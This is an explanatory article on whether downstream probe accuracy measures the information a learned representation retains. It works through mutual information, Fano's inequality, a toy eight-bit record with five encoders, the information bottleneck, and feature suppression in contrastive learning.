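# Downstream accuracy as a measure of the information a representation retains, and the alternatives

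## What does it mean for a representation to retain information?

In machine learning, a representation is the vector or code that a model, called an encoder, computes from an input such as a photograph or a sentence for use in later predictions. Researchers usually judge an encoder by its downstream accuracy. They fix the encoder, train a classifier to predict some label from its representations, and report how often the classifier is right on new examples. This score is easy to obtain and to compare across encoders. High accuracy does not show that the representation has kept most of the input, although people also loosely read it that way. A classifier can be right every time even if the representation has lost nearly everything about the input except the label.

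Throughout, X is the input, Z is its representation, and Y is the target of a downstream task. A downstream task is a prediction problem solved from Z while the encoder is held fixed.

### How researchers score a representation

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, divide the use of a representation into learning, evaluation and deployment. During learning, an encoder trains on a pretext objective, with or without labels. During evaluation, a researcher tests the resulting representation on a labelled dataset. Deployment can mean solving tasks on users' data or releasing the encoder's weights for anyone to use. The deployment task may differ from the evaluation task, in which case the user has reason to ask what else the representation contains.

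Researchers usually evaluate a representation with a probe, a model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the representation while the encoder's weights stay frozen. Most probes are linear. For a representation z of n numbers and a task with c classes, the probe computes Wz, where W is a c × n matrix of weights, and picks the class with the largest output. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025), which compares encoders on spotting dividing cells, calls this approach "widely adopted" and cites its small number of trainable weights as an advantage when labels are scarce. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) uses a typical procedure for images. It freezes a copy of the pretrained encoder, averages the encoder's outputs over the patches of each image, and trains a linear classifier on those averages. It then reports the mean accuracy of five runs on a separate test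 set.

The alternative to freezing the encoder is fine-tuning, which keeps adjusting it while the classifier learns. *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (2026) avoids fine-tuning because it makes it hard to tell whether a good score came from the original representation or from the extra training. The paper instead averages the frozen encoder's last layer over all the tokens of a text and fits two simple classifiers to the result, a linear one and a nearest-neighbour one, which labels each text by the training examples closest to it.

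*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes as a diagnostic for studying what each layer of a network contributes. By 2020, probe accuracy had become a main result. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) presented SimCLR, a method for training image encoders without labels. A linear classifier trained on SimCLR's representations had a correct top prediction for 76.5% of images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This matched the accuracy of a standard network trained with labels from the start.

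Careful experimenters repeat the measurement to reduce the error in the accuracy estimate. For each setting, *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) trains four separate encoders and runs five probes on each, for 20 runs in all. It chooses hyperparameters on a validation set and reports accuracy on a test set. Using that accuracy to judge the worth of the representation requires a further assumption, which papers seldom state. *An Empirical Study on Improving SimCLR's Nonlinear Projection Head* (2024) does state it, treating linear separability of the features as "a valid proxy for the quality of learned representations". But "quality" is vague, and asking whether accuracy is a proxy for information requires a definition of information that doesn't refer to accuracy.

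### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

That definition comes from information theory. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about the value of a variable. For a variable U that takes the value u with probability p(u), the entropy is

H(U) = Σ p(u) · log₂(1/p(u)),

measured in bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable with n equally likely values has log₂ n bits, which is also the most that any variable with n values can have, as Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, a set of lecture notes, proves. The formula is less arbitrary than it looks. Claude Shannon showed in *Mathematical Theory of Communication* that, up to the choice of unit, it is the only one to meet three modest requirements. Uncertainty should change smoothly with the probabilities. It should grow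 with the number of equally likely outcomes. And splitting one choice into two successive choices should leave the total unchanged, once each stage has its proper weight.

In an example adapted from Tulsiani, two lamps are each on or off, at least one is on, and the three possible combinations are equally likely. The first lamp is then on with probability 2/3, so its entropy is (2/3)·log₂(3/2) + (1/3)·log₂ 3 = 0.918 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit of a fair coin.

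Conditional entropy, H(U|V), is the average uncertainty about U that remains for someone who knows V. Suppose an observer can see only the second lamp. A third of the time that lamp is off, so the first lamp must be on and no uncertainty remains. The other two thirds of the time the second lamp is on, and the first is as likely to be on as off, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The average is 0.667 bits.

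Mutual information is the difference between the two, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another:

I(U;V) = H(U) − H(U|V).

The mutual information between the lamps is 0.918 − 0.667, or about 0.25 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so each lamp gives the same amount of information about the other. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the variables are independent. Reversibly relabelling the values of either variable doesn't change it.

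The information one variable gives about another can depend on what an observer already knows. Conditional mutual information, I(U;V|W), is the average reduction in uncertainty about U from learning V, for someone who already knows W. It can exceed the unconditional mutual information, I(U;V). Let U and V be the results of tossing two fair coins, and let W record only whether they differ (their exclusive or, XOR). The tosses are independent, so I(U;V) = 0. But an observer who knows W can work out one result from the other, so I(U;V|W) = 1 bit. Similarly, W alone gives no information about either result, but combined with one result it determines the other.

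The two kinds of mutual information combine by a chain rule. What U and V together reveal about W equals what U reveals, plus what V adds for someone who already knows U:

I(U,V;W) = I(U;W) + I(V;W|U).

### Why an encoder cannot add information

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define a representation Z as any function of the input X, possibly a random one. An encoder may add noise, but the noise must be independent of the label Y and everything else in the problem. Z therefore provides no information about Y beyond what X provides, which means I(Z;Y|X) = 0.

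The data processing inequality, I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), follows from this. A representation Z therefore cannot carry more information about a label Y than the input X does. The two-line proof applies the chain rule to the information X and Z jointly carry about Y, once with X first and once with Z first.

I(X,Z;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(Z;Y|X) = I(X;Y) + 0

I(X,Z;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z)

The left sides are equal, so I(X;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z). The inequality holds because the last term cannot be negative. That term is the label information that the encoder discarded, which someone who has Z could still gain from the input.

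When that term is zero, I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y) and Z is a sufficient representation for Y, meaning that it keeps everything the input reveals about Y. Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* that a model with access to a sufficient representation must be able to predict the label at least as accurately as one with access to the raw input. This guarantee covers the best possible predictor, not whichever one a researcher trains. Sufficiency is relative to a target, so a representation of a face may be sufficient for telling whether the person is smiling but useless for telling who it is.

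How much information an encoder retains is a separate question from how much it should retain. Among sufficient representations, Achille and Soatto prefer the minimal one, with the smallest I(X;Z), because any additional information is a nuisance for the task. For example, a classifier may wrongly rely on lighting or camera angle if either happens to correlate with the label in the training data. This preference seems right for an encoder with one known task, but less attractive when the task may change.

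### Three things "retains information" can mean

When people say that a representation Z retains information, they may mean information about the whole input X, measured by I(X;Z) (the information retained), or about a single target Y, measured by I(Z;Y) (the label information). They also use the phrase for how easily a predictor can extract the information, which neither quantity measures.

An exact identity links the two mutual informations. Take the simplest case, a deterministic encoder and a label that is a function of the input, such as the species of the animal in a photograph. The input then fixes the representation, so H(Z|X) = 0 and the information retained is just the entropy of the representation, I(X;Z) = H(Z). Adding and subtracting H(Z|Y) splits that entropy in two:

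H(Z) = [H(Z) − H(Z|Y)] + H(Z|Y).

The bracket is I(Z;Y) by definition. The remainder, H(Z|Y), is the variety left in the representation among inputs that share a label. Because the input accounts for all of that variety, it equals I(X;Z|Y). So

I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y).

The result also holds for noisy encoders, and the proof uses the chain rule twice, as it did for the data processing inequality. Federici and colleagues call the two terms on the right predictive and superfluous information. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) uses the names relevant and irrelevant for the same split. All four adjectives are relative to Y, so information that is superfluous for naming the species may be what someone needs to count the animals.

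A downstream score measures how well a classifier predicts Y from Z. Of the two terms, only I(Z;Y) limits this, so the score does not determine I(X;Z|Y), the information Z retains about the input beyond the label. Federici and colleagues show that, for an input with finitely many values, this second term can lie anywhere between zero and H(X|Y), the uncertainty about the input that remains once the label is known. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks on inputs of 12 binary digits, with all 4,096 patterns equally likely, so the input had 12 bits of entropy. The yes-or-no label shared about 0.99 bits with it. By these bounds, a layer that kept all the label information could in principle have retained between 0.99 and 12 bits of the input. They plotted every layer by both I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y), since neither number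 determines the other. With so few patterns, they could tabulate the joint distributions directly after sorting each neuron's output into 30 bins. Nobody can do that for natural images or text, and estimating mutual information from samples is itself hard.

Mutual information does not depend on how easily the information can be read out. Whitney and colleagues give the example of an intercepted message in cipher, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plan however long the cipher would take to break. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledge the same property as a drawback of their approach. Randomly shuffling the input patterns may turn a simple rule for the label into a very complicated one without changing the mutual information.

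The difference shows up in ordinary networks too. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* found that classes become steadily easier to separate with a linear probe from one layer to the next. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so by the data processing inequality, label information cannot increase from layer to layer. (Achille and Soatto note that in networks with shortcuts around layers, the blocks still form such a chain.) The probe's score therefore improves because later layers put existing information into a form that a linear classifier can use, not because they add label information. Usable information, which counts only what a specified family of predictors can extract, is an attempt to measure this third sense directly.

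### The eight-bit record and its five encoders

We can compute all of this exactly in a toy case. The input X is a record with four independent, uniformly distributed features. A and B take two values each (1 bit each), C takes four (2 bits) and D takes sixteen (4 bits). There are 256 equally likely records, so H(X) = 8 bits. The downstream task is to predict A.

Five encoders process the record. The label-only encoder stores only A. The full copy stores everything. The mixed copy stores A XOR B in place of A and keeps B, C and D unchanged. The noisy copy stores B, C and D correctly but randomly flips A 10% of the time. The parity-only encoder stores only A XOR B.

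For the four deterministic encoders, the information retained is the entropy of the stored code. Label-only and parity-only each store one fair bit, so each retains 1 bit. The full copy retains 8 bits. The mixed copy also retains 8 bits because its code is reversible, since XORing the first stored bit with B recovers A.

The noisy copy's code still has 8 bits of entropy, since a fair bit stays fair after random flips, but some of that entropy is noise. For someone who knows the record, the only uncertainty is whether A was flipped, which amounts to 0.1·log₂(10) + 0.9·log₂(1/0.9) = 0.469 bits. The code therefore retains 8 − 0.469 = 7.53 bits of information. An error rate of one in ten removes almost half a bit because the errors are unmarked, which makes every stored value of A slightly uncertain. With a flip rate of 50%, the stored bit would still match A half the time but would give no information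 about it.

The table splits each total by the identity above, with A as the label.

| Encoder | What it stores | Information retained (bits) | Of which about A | Of which other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Full copy | A, B, C, D | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Mixed copy | A XOR B, B, C, D | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Noisy copy | A with 10% flips, B, C, D | 7.53 | 0.53 | 7 |
| Parity-only | A XOR B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

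Label-only, full copy and mixed copy are all sufficient for A, although label-only retains only an eighth as much information as either of the other two. The noisy copy is not sufficient for A, but it retains over seven times as much of the record as label-only. Label-only and parity-only retain the same amount of information but share none of it. The parity bit is independent of A, B, C and D individually, so it carries information only about the relation between A and B. The full copy and the mixed copy have the same values in every column of the table. They differ only in readout, since a predictor can take A directly from the full copy but has to combine two stored bits to get it from the mixed copy.

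## How many bits does an accuracy score guarantee?

A classifier can predict a label only as well as the information in the representation allows. High accuracy therefore implies a minimum amount of mutual information, I(Z;Y), between the representation Z and the label Y. Fano's inequality gives that minimum in bits. Robert Fano derived it in the early 1950s to study how well a receiver can recover a message from a noisy channel. Here the label is the message and the representation is the channel's output.

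### Deriving the bound

Suppose the label Y takes one of K values and a probe guesses it from Z with error rate e, so its accuracy is 1 − e. The proof, as given in *Quantum information theory*, introduces an error variable E, which is 1 when the guess is wrong and 0 when it is right. It then expands the joint uncertainty about E and Y given Z in two ways. Both use the chain rule for entropy, by which the uncertainty about a pair of variables equals the uncertainty about one plus the uncertainty about the other once the first is known.

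Take the label first. Someone who has Z can work out the probe's guess, and someone who also knows the label can see whether that guess is wrong. E then adds no uncertainty, so

H(E,Y|Z) = H(Y|Z).

Now take the error variable first:

H(E,Y|Z) = H(E|Z) + H(Y|E,Z).

The uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong is at most h(e) = e·log₂(1/e) + (1 − e)·log₂(1/(1 − e)), the entropy of an event with probability e. If the guess is right, the label is simply the guess and nothing remains uncertain. If it is wrong, K − 1 labels are still possible, which leaves at most log₂(K − 1) bits, and this happens a fraction e of the time. Putting the two calculations together gives Fano's inequality:

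H(Y|Z) ≤ h(e) + e·log₂(K − 1).

When the K classes are equally likely, H(Y) = log₂ K, and subtracting the remaining uncertainty gives a lower bound on label information:

I(Z;Y) ≥ log₂ K − h(e) − e·log₂(K − 1).

The proof holds for any probe, however inaccurate. A weak probe gives a smaller guarantee, and any improvement to a probe that already beats chance raises the guarantee. This guarantee is also a lower bound on the information retained, I(X;Z), because I(X;Z) equals the label information plus a nonnegative term.

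*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives a simpler form, which rearranges to a guarantee of (1 − e)·log₂ K − 1 bits. This form is easier to compute but weaker, and it guarantees nothing when there are only two classes.

### What typical scores guarantee

With 10 equally likely classes, the label has 3.32 bits of entropy. At 90% accuracy, h(0.1) is 0.47 bits and the last term is 0.1·log₂ 9, or 0.32 bits, so the score guarantees the remaining 2.54 bits. The simpler form would give 1.99 bits. With 1,000 classes and 80% accuracy, the guarantee is 9.97 − 0.72 − 1.99, or about 7.25 bits.

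The lower score guarantees nearly three times as much information because its task has more classes, so accuracies on different tasks are hard to compare as amounts of information. Zheng and Benjamini (2016) raise this problem for brain imaging in *Estimating mutual information in high dimensions via classification error*. Researchers in that field typically use classification accuracy to quantify the information in a brain region, but accuracy depends on how many classes the experimenter chose and which ones.

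If the classes are not equally likely, H(Y) replaces log₂ K in the bound. For example, if 1% of patients have a disease, the label has only 0.081 bits of entropy. A classifier that ignores the representation and always predicts "healthy" is 99% accurate, and the bound correctly guarantees zero bits. Even 99.5% accuracy guarantees only 0.035 bits.

The guarantee cannot exceed H(Y), because the error terms only subtract from H(Y). A perfect score on a 10-class task guarantees at most 3.32 bits. SimCLR's 76.5% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes with equal numbers of test images, guarantees about 6.8 bits. Nobody knows the entropy of natural photographs, but good compression software needs many thousands of bits to store one.

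The eight-bit record has the same problem on a small scale. Its label A has 1 bit of entropy, so no score on A can guarantee more than 1 bit. Label-only and the full copy both allow perfect accuracy, which guarantees 1 bit, although label-only retains 1 bit and the full copy 8. The noisy copy allows at most 90% accuracy, which guarantees 0.53 bits, although the copy retains 7.53. Someone choosing by accuracy would therefore prefer label-only to the noisy copy. Guaranteeing all 8 bits with a single task would require a perfect score on a task with 256 equally likely classes, which in effect means identifying the whole record.

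The bound applies to the probe's true error rate, which a test set only estimates. If a probe gets 90% of 1,000 test examples right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from roughly 88% to 92%. For a balanced two-class task, those limits guarantee 0.47 and 0.60 bits, and the lower figure is the safer one to report.

### Accuracy can misrank representations on the label itself

Accuracy on A can rank representations in the wrong order even for label information alone, leaving aside B, C and D, which it was never meant to measure.

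Suppose two representations encode a fair binary label. Representation P reveals the label 70% of the time and is otherwise blank. Representation Q always contains a value for the label, but that value has a 10% chance of being flipped.

P removes all uncertainty in 70% of cases and none in the rest, so it carries 0.70 bits about the label. A classifier can only guess when P is blank, so its best accuracy is 0.70 + 0.30/2 = 85%. Q allows a higher accuracy, 90%, but carries less information about the label, 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits.

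To see why, let q be the chance that the best guess is wrong for a particular value of the representation. The error rate is the average of q, and the remaining uncertainty is the average of h(q). As q goes from 0 to 1/2, h(q) rises from 0 to 1 along a curve that lies above the straight line 2q. At q = 0.1, for example, the line is at 0.2 bits and the curve is at 0.47. Q has the same q in every case, so its average uncertainty lies on the curve. P has only cases where q is 0 or 1/2, where the curve meets the line, so its average lies on the line. Concentrating the chance of error in a few cases therefore leaves less uncertainty for the same error rate.

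Which representation is more useful depends on the decision. A doctor who can order another test when the first is inconclusive may well prefer P, whereas someone who has to answer every time and pays equally for each mistake should prefer Q. (Comparing representations over all possible decisions is a separate problem.)

Frénay, Doquire and Verleysen (2013), in *Theoretical and empirical study on the potential inadequacy of mutual information*, give a medical example of the same reversal. Two classes of patient are equally common, and a doctor can run only one of two tests. The first is wrong for 26.5% of patients and provides 0.167 bits about the class. The second is wrong for 31.4% but provides 0.217 bits. About 19% of patients get a result on the second test that almost settles the diagnosis. The rest get the other result, which leaves a 38.5% chance of error.

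They also measured how often such reversals happen. In three simulations of two-class problems, each with a million random pairs of discrete features, the feature with more information about the label had the higher error rate in 0.6%, 4.6% and 3.8% of pairs. They then selected features one at a time by mutual information on three real datasets. On the worst of these, a set of handwritten digits, 7.8% of the steps did not add the feature that gave the highest accuracy. In 95% of those steps, accuracy was less than 2 percentage points below the best available. Most reversals involved features that were close on both measures.

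This is good evidence that the two rankings usually agree about label information when features come from similar sources. It is weaker evidence about encoders, because they are not random draws. Two training methods might differ systematically in whether uncertainty about the label is spread evenly across inputs or concentrated in a few, and the rankings could then disagree more often.

### When the bound is tight and when it is loose

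Fano's bound is tight, meaning the label information equals the guarantee, when the chance of error is the same for every value of the representation and all the other classes are equally likely after an error. With two classes, only one alternative remains after an error, so the second condition always holds. Q and the noisy copy both satisfy the first condition, so the bound gives their label information exactly. Hu and Xing (2012) confirm in *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* that for two classes no stronger guarantee can follow from the error rate alone.

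Label information can exceed the guarantee, but only up to a limit. *A Tight Upper Bound on Mutual Information* (Hledík, Sokolowski and Tkačik, 2018) discusses this limit. If e is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve, and is no more than 1/2, then at least 2e bits of uncertainty about the label remain. Label information is therefore at most H(Y) − 2e, and P lies exactly on this limit. *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (Sason and Verdú, 2017) lists the same result among the established bounds, in the form e ≤ H(Y|Z)/2.

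The table works out both limits for equally likely classes.

| Classes | Accuracy | Guaranteed label information (bits) | Maximum, if no classifier could score higher (bits) | Entropy of the label (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 0.39 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.53 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.74 | 2.32 | 3.32 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.54 | 3.12 | 3.32 |
| 10 | 99% | 3.21 | 3.30 | 3.32 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 7.25 | 9.57 | 9.97 |

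For 10 classes, the gap is less than 0.1 bits at 99% accuracy and more than 1.5 bits at 50%. *Information Transfer Rate in BCIs* (2023), which applies Fano's inequality to brain–computer interfaces, also notes that the bound becomes looser as errors increase.

Two accuracies show which representation has more label information only if the ranges of bits consistent with them do not overlap. At 85%, P could have up to 0.70 bits. To be sure of having more, a competitor on the same label would need about 95% accuracy, which guarantees 0.71 bits.

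Even that comparison assumes that 85% is the best possible score for P. Researchers measure the accuracy of the probe they trained, and a better probe or more training data might raise it. The measured score still guarantees a minimum number of bits, but it doesn't set a maximum. Whitney and colleagues give an example in which adding training data reverses which of two representations scores higher. The input is a string of d bits, and the label is the parity of a hidden subset of them (whether the number of ones is odd or even). One representation is the label with random flips, and the other is the raw string, which contains all the information about the label. With far fewer than d labelled examples, the noisy label gives better accuracy. With enough examples, a learner can solve for the hidden subset and predict perfectly from the raw string.

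### Recovering what accuracy discards

Measuring a probe's accuracy takes two steps, and each can lose information. The probe turns the representation into a guess, and the evaluation then records only whether the guess was right. *Rethinking Fano's Inequality in Ensemble Learning* (2022) makes the first step explicit. Fano's inequality limits the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the guess, and the data processing inequality extends this limit to the observation used to make the guess, because the observation is at least as informative about the label.

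A confusion matrix, the table of how often each true class receives each guess, undoes the second step. Suppose a probe on a balanced 10-class task is 90% accurate and only confuses classes within fixed pairs, such as cats and dogs. Each guess then leaves two possible classes, with odds of nine to one. The remaining uncertainty is h(0.1), or 0.47 bits, so the confusion matrix guarantees 2.85 bits. The accuracy alone guarantees only 2.54 bits, because the errors could be spread evenly over all nine other classes.

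The confusion matrix still leaves out the probe's confidence in each guess. If a classifier tosses a coin when P is blank, its guesses carry 0.39 bits about the label. If it always guesses the same class instead, its accuracy is still 85% but its guesses carry 0.49 bits. Both fall short of the 0.70 bits in P because a guess made from a blank looks the same as one made with certainty.

Log loss keeps the confidence. The probe gives a probability for every class, and its penalty on each example is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the true class. The average penalty, also called cross-entropy, is never less than H(Y|Z) and equals it when the probabilities are exactly right. This gives another lower bound, which Whitney and colleagues use:

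I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − average log loss.

The bound becomes tight when the probe is flexible enough and has unlimited data. With limited data or a restricted probe, the right-hand side is closer to a measure of usable information.

For P, an ideal probe has a loss of 0 bits when the label is visible and 1 bit when it is blank. Its average loss is 0.30 bits, which guarantees the full 0.70 bits. For Q, an ideal probe assigns 90% probability to the answer shown. Its loss is 0.15 bits when that answer is right and 3.32 bits when it is wrong. The average is 0.47 bits, which guarantees 0.53 bits. Log loss therefore ranks P and Q correctly.

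But the log-loss guarantee depends on well-judged probabilities. Suppose a probe on Q is overconfident and assigns 99.9% probability to every guess. Its guesses are the same as before, so its accuracy is still 90% and Fano's inequality still guarantees 0.53 bits. However, the loss on each error is now almost 10 bits, which raises the average loss to 0.998 bits and reduces the log-loss guarantee to almost nothing. Both bounds are valid, so a researcher can compute both and use the larger.

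Most classifiers also minimise log loss during training. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) shows that minimising its average over the data distribution implies maximising the mutual information between the categories and the network's activity just before the decision layer. This is a reason to expect trained classifiers to hold a lot of information about the label, but the result does not cover other information in the input.

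### Decoding and information in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have long faced the same choice between two kinds of measure. They record a group of neurons while a person or animal perceives a stimulus, and want to know how much the activity reveals about the stimulus. They can train an algorithm to guess the stimulus from the activity and report how often it is right, which is called decoding, or they can calculate the mutual information between stimulus and response.

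A decoder that returns only the most likely stimulus discards the information in the response about the others. For example, a neuron might fire slowly when a dot appears on the left of a screen, faster when it is in the centre and fastest when it is on the right. If the neuron fires slightly faster than is usual for the centre, the decoder will answer "centre". This answer leaves out that the dot could still be on the right but is almost certainly not on the left.

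The size of this loss varies. For head-direction cells in primates, which signal where the head is pointing, a decoder based on Bayes' theorem kept about 95% of the available information. In another experiment, a decoder used the activity of 19 units, recorded from patients with electrodes implanted for clinical reasons, to guess which of 32 pictures a patient was seeing. Its accuracy was 35.4%, against 3.1% by chance. By Fano's inequality, this guarantees only 0.86 of the 5 bits needed to identify the picture. But the errors had a pattern. The decoder could tell which person or object the patient was seeing but confused different pictures of the same person, so the responses carried more information than the accuracy guaranteed.

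Decoding remains popular partly because mutual information is hard to estimate from a limited number of trials. If each of 10 neurons has four distinguishable levels of response, the group has over a million possible joint responses, and an unbiased estimate needs roughly that many trials per stimulus. A common compromise is to calculate mutual information from the decoder's confusion matrix, which has only as many rows and columns as there are stimuli. Hledík and colleagues point out that this gives a lower bound, and that the gap between it and the true value is unknown. They provide a matching upper bound that uses the whole confusion matrix, but it holds only if the decoder always picks the most probable stimulus. High mutual information also has a drawback as a measure, because the rest of the brain may be unable to use all of that information.

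### A recent use of the bound

In *Why the Brain Consolidates*, Fountas, Oomerjee and colleagues (2026) use Fano's inequality to measure label information. They propose that the brain improves stored memories offline by discarding details that do not help predict outcomes. In one test, they froze an image encoder and trained a small network, the refiner, to adjust each representation over several steps without seeing the image again. A separate readout network predicted the label. They report that, on five image datasets, label information rose with refinement while a rough estimate of the information retained about the image fell.

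For a given dataset, K and H(Y) are fixed, so the Fano bound on label information depends only on the readout's error rate. Plotting the bound therefore shows the improvement in accuracy again, in different units. The true label information cannot have risen, because at test time the refiner receives only the current representation. The refiner must have made existing label information easier to read out, as the later layers of an ordinary network do, which lowered the readout's error rate and raised the bound.

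## Can a representation lose information without losing accuracy?

A representation can lose most of its information without losing accuracy. In the eight-bit record, the label-only encoder drops seven of the eight bits and still allows perfect accuracy on A. Training can push real encoders in the same direction. Some training objectives penalize the encoder for keeping any information beyond the label, while others stop rewarding new information once the encoder has found an easy way to do well. In both cases, the score on the chosen task may not change.

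### Training that penalises extra information

The information bottleneck is an objective designed to produce this loss. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) wanted to define the relevant information in a signal mathematically. In one of their examples, recorded speech, a transcript has far less entropy than the sound wave, so someone who needs only the words can compress the recording a great deal, but identifying the speaker requires other parts of the signal. Relevance therefore depends on a second variable, Y, which the designer has to choose.

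Their method looks for the encoder that minimises

I(X;Z) − β·I(Z;Y).

The objective penalizes the first term, the information retained, and rewards the second, the label information. β sets how many retained bits one bit about the label justifies. At β = 0 the best encoder gives every input the same code. As β grows, it makes finer distinctions between inputs if they help to predict Y. The review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) explains that a trade-off is needed because most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic, so a designer usually has to give up a little label information to compress further.

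Since I(X;Z) equals I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y), the objective can also take the form

I(X;Z|Y) − (β − 1)·I(Z;Y).

When β is above 1, keeping label information lowers an encoder's score, and each bit about anything else raises it by 1. With A as the label, the full copy scores 8 − β and the label-only encoder scores 1 − β, the lowest, and therefore best, score any encoder can reach.

Ordinary classifiers train on log loss alone, which neither penalizes nor rewards extra information. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby conjectured that such networks still compress their inputs late in training, but other researchers dispute this. The evidence is clearer that higher accuracy can come with less reusable features. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) compared several losses by training eight networks on ImageNet with each. Networks trained with the standard log loss had the lowest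 ImageNet accuracy, but their frozen features did best when simple classifiers reused them on other image datasets. The comparison doesn't show how much of this difference came from losing information and how much from making it harder for a simple classifier to extract.

### What contrastive training discards

Contrastive methods such as SimCLR make two altered copies, or views, of each image by random augmentations such as cropping and colour changes. The encoder has to give the two views of one image similar representations and keep views of different images apart. For view i, whose partner is view j, the loss is

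−log [ exp(s(i,j)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i,r)/τ) ],

where s is the cosine similarity of two representations, the sum runs over every other view r in the batch, and τ is a setting called the temperature. In effect, this is the log loss of a classifier that has to pick out the partner from the batch.

A property that the augmentations change at random does not help the model find a view's partner. If the augmentations redrew feature D of the eight-bit record for every view, the two views would share only A, B and C, and storing D would make partners look less alike. *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (2022) shows more generally that contrastive training tends to remove information about a later task that only one of the views contains, and some tasks need that information.

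*Feature Dropout* (2022) points out that common augmentations alter colour, which helps to identify bird species, and brightness, which helps to tell the time of day. It also argues that researchers don't want complete invariance, because they could convert every image to greyscale but don't, since many tasks need colour. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) tried to keep some of this information by also training the encoder to predict the augmentations. Performance improved on various later tasks, which suggests that ordinary training had been discarding useful information, or at least making it harder to extract.

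### Feature suppression

An encoder can also fail to encode features that both views share because an easier feature already identifies the matching view, a problem called feature suppression. In a batch of four eight-bit records, for example, D alone distinguishes a record from the other three 82% of the time, so A, B and C can add little.

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, made the first systematic study. In one experiment they trained SimCLR on images containing two handwritten digits, one always 20 pixels wide and the other ranging from 20 to 80 pixels. They then fitted linear probes to recognise digits of each size, shown one at a time. For comparison, they trained the same network with labels.

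| Width of second digit (pixels) | SimCLR, second digit (%) | SimCLR, 20-pixel digit (%) | Trained with labels, 20-pixel digit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.1 |
| 40 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| 50 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 99.2 |
| 60 | 99.1 | 24.9 | 99.1 |
| 80 | 99.4 | 20.3 | 99.0 |

Testing only the second digit would have shown a slight improvement and missed the collapse in accuracy on the small digit. A lower temperature made the collapse less severe, but accuracy still fell to 39.9% at the largest size.

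In another experiment, Chen, Luo and Li attached a few random bits to each image, using the same bits in both views of it. These bits ruined SimCLR's representation of the picture itself. Larger batches reduce the effect, but the batch size would have to grow exponentially with the number of bits. The bits had much less effect on a variational autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, then showed that better optimisation would not necessarily help. By their definition, an encoder suppresses a feature if its outputs have the same distribution for every value of the feature, so the representation alone gives no information about it. They proved that, for idealised data and unlimited comparison images, an encoder that suppresses a given feature and one that fully separates its values can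 both reach the lowest possible loss.

They also trained 33 encoders on synthetic images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with lower contrastive loss tended to make fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. Making the matching task harder reduced errors on shape and texture but increased them on colour. Their remedy, implicit feature modification, shifts the representations during training to weaken whichever features currently identify the partner, so the encoder has to learn others as well. It reduced suppression and improved results on ordinary and medical images.

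Later work looked for causes and other remedies. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) attributed much of the problem to low-dimensional representations and poor augmentations, and found that larger representations reduced it. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) trains models in stages, adding new features while preserving those already learned. The weakness is still easy to reproduce in SimCLR. When *Zero-Flow Encoders* put a different watermark on each training image, SimCLR's loss quickly fell to zero, which left little training signal for learning what the image showed.

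In *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose an objective that spreads different images apart relative to the variation between views of the same image. They trained an encoder on images of white blood cells and adapted it to diagnose a rare leukaemia. It outperformed the other label-free methods they tried, though the final test had only 24 patients.

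Wu and colleagues count a feature as suppressed whenever a linear readout cannot recover it exactly, and they note that the information may still be present. This condition is much weaker than Robinson and colleagues' definition, and linear probes can establish only the weaker one. In the digit experiment, a probe on an untrained network scored 16.5% on the small digit. Random weights need not erase a digit, so SimCLR's 20.3% doesn't prove that training erased it.

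In *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, Tonmoy (2026) added a large amount of recorded speech to the training data of a model that matches sounds to text. The model's accuracy rose from 13.3% to 89.4% at recognising spoken keywords but fell from 34.8% to 21.1% at recognising the speaker's emotion. Further training on 29,428 clips whose captions mentioned emotion or sounds such as laughter made almost no difference. The captions also described the scene, so the model could match clips to captions using background sounds such as ducks or traffic.

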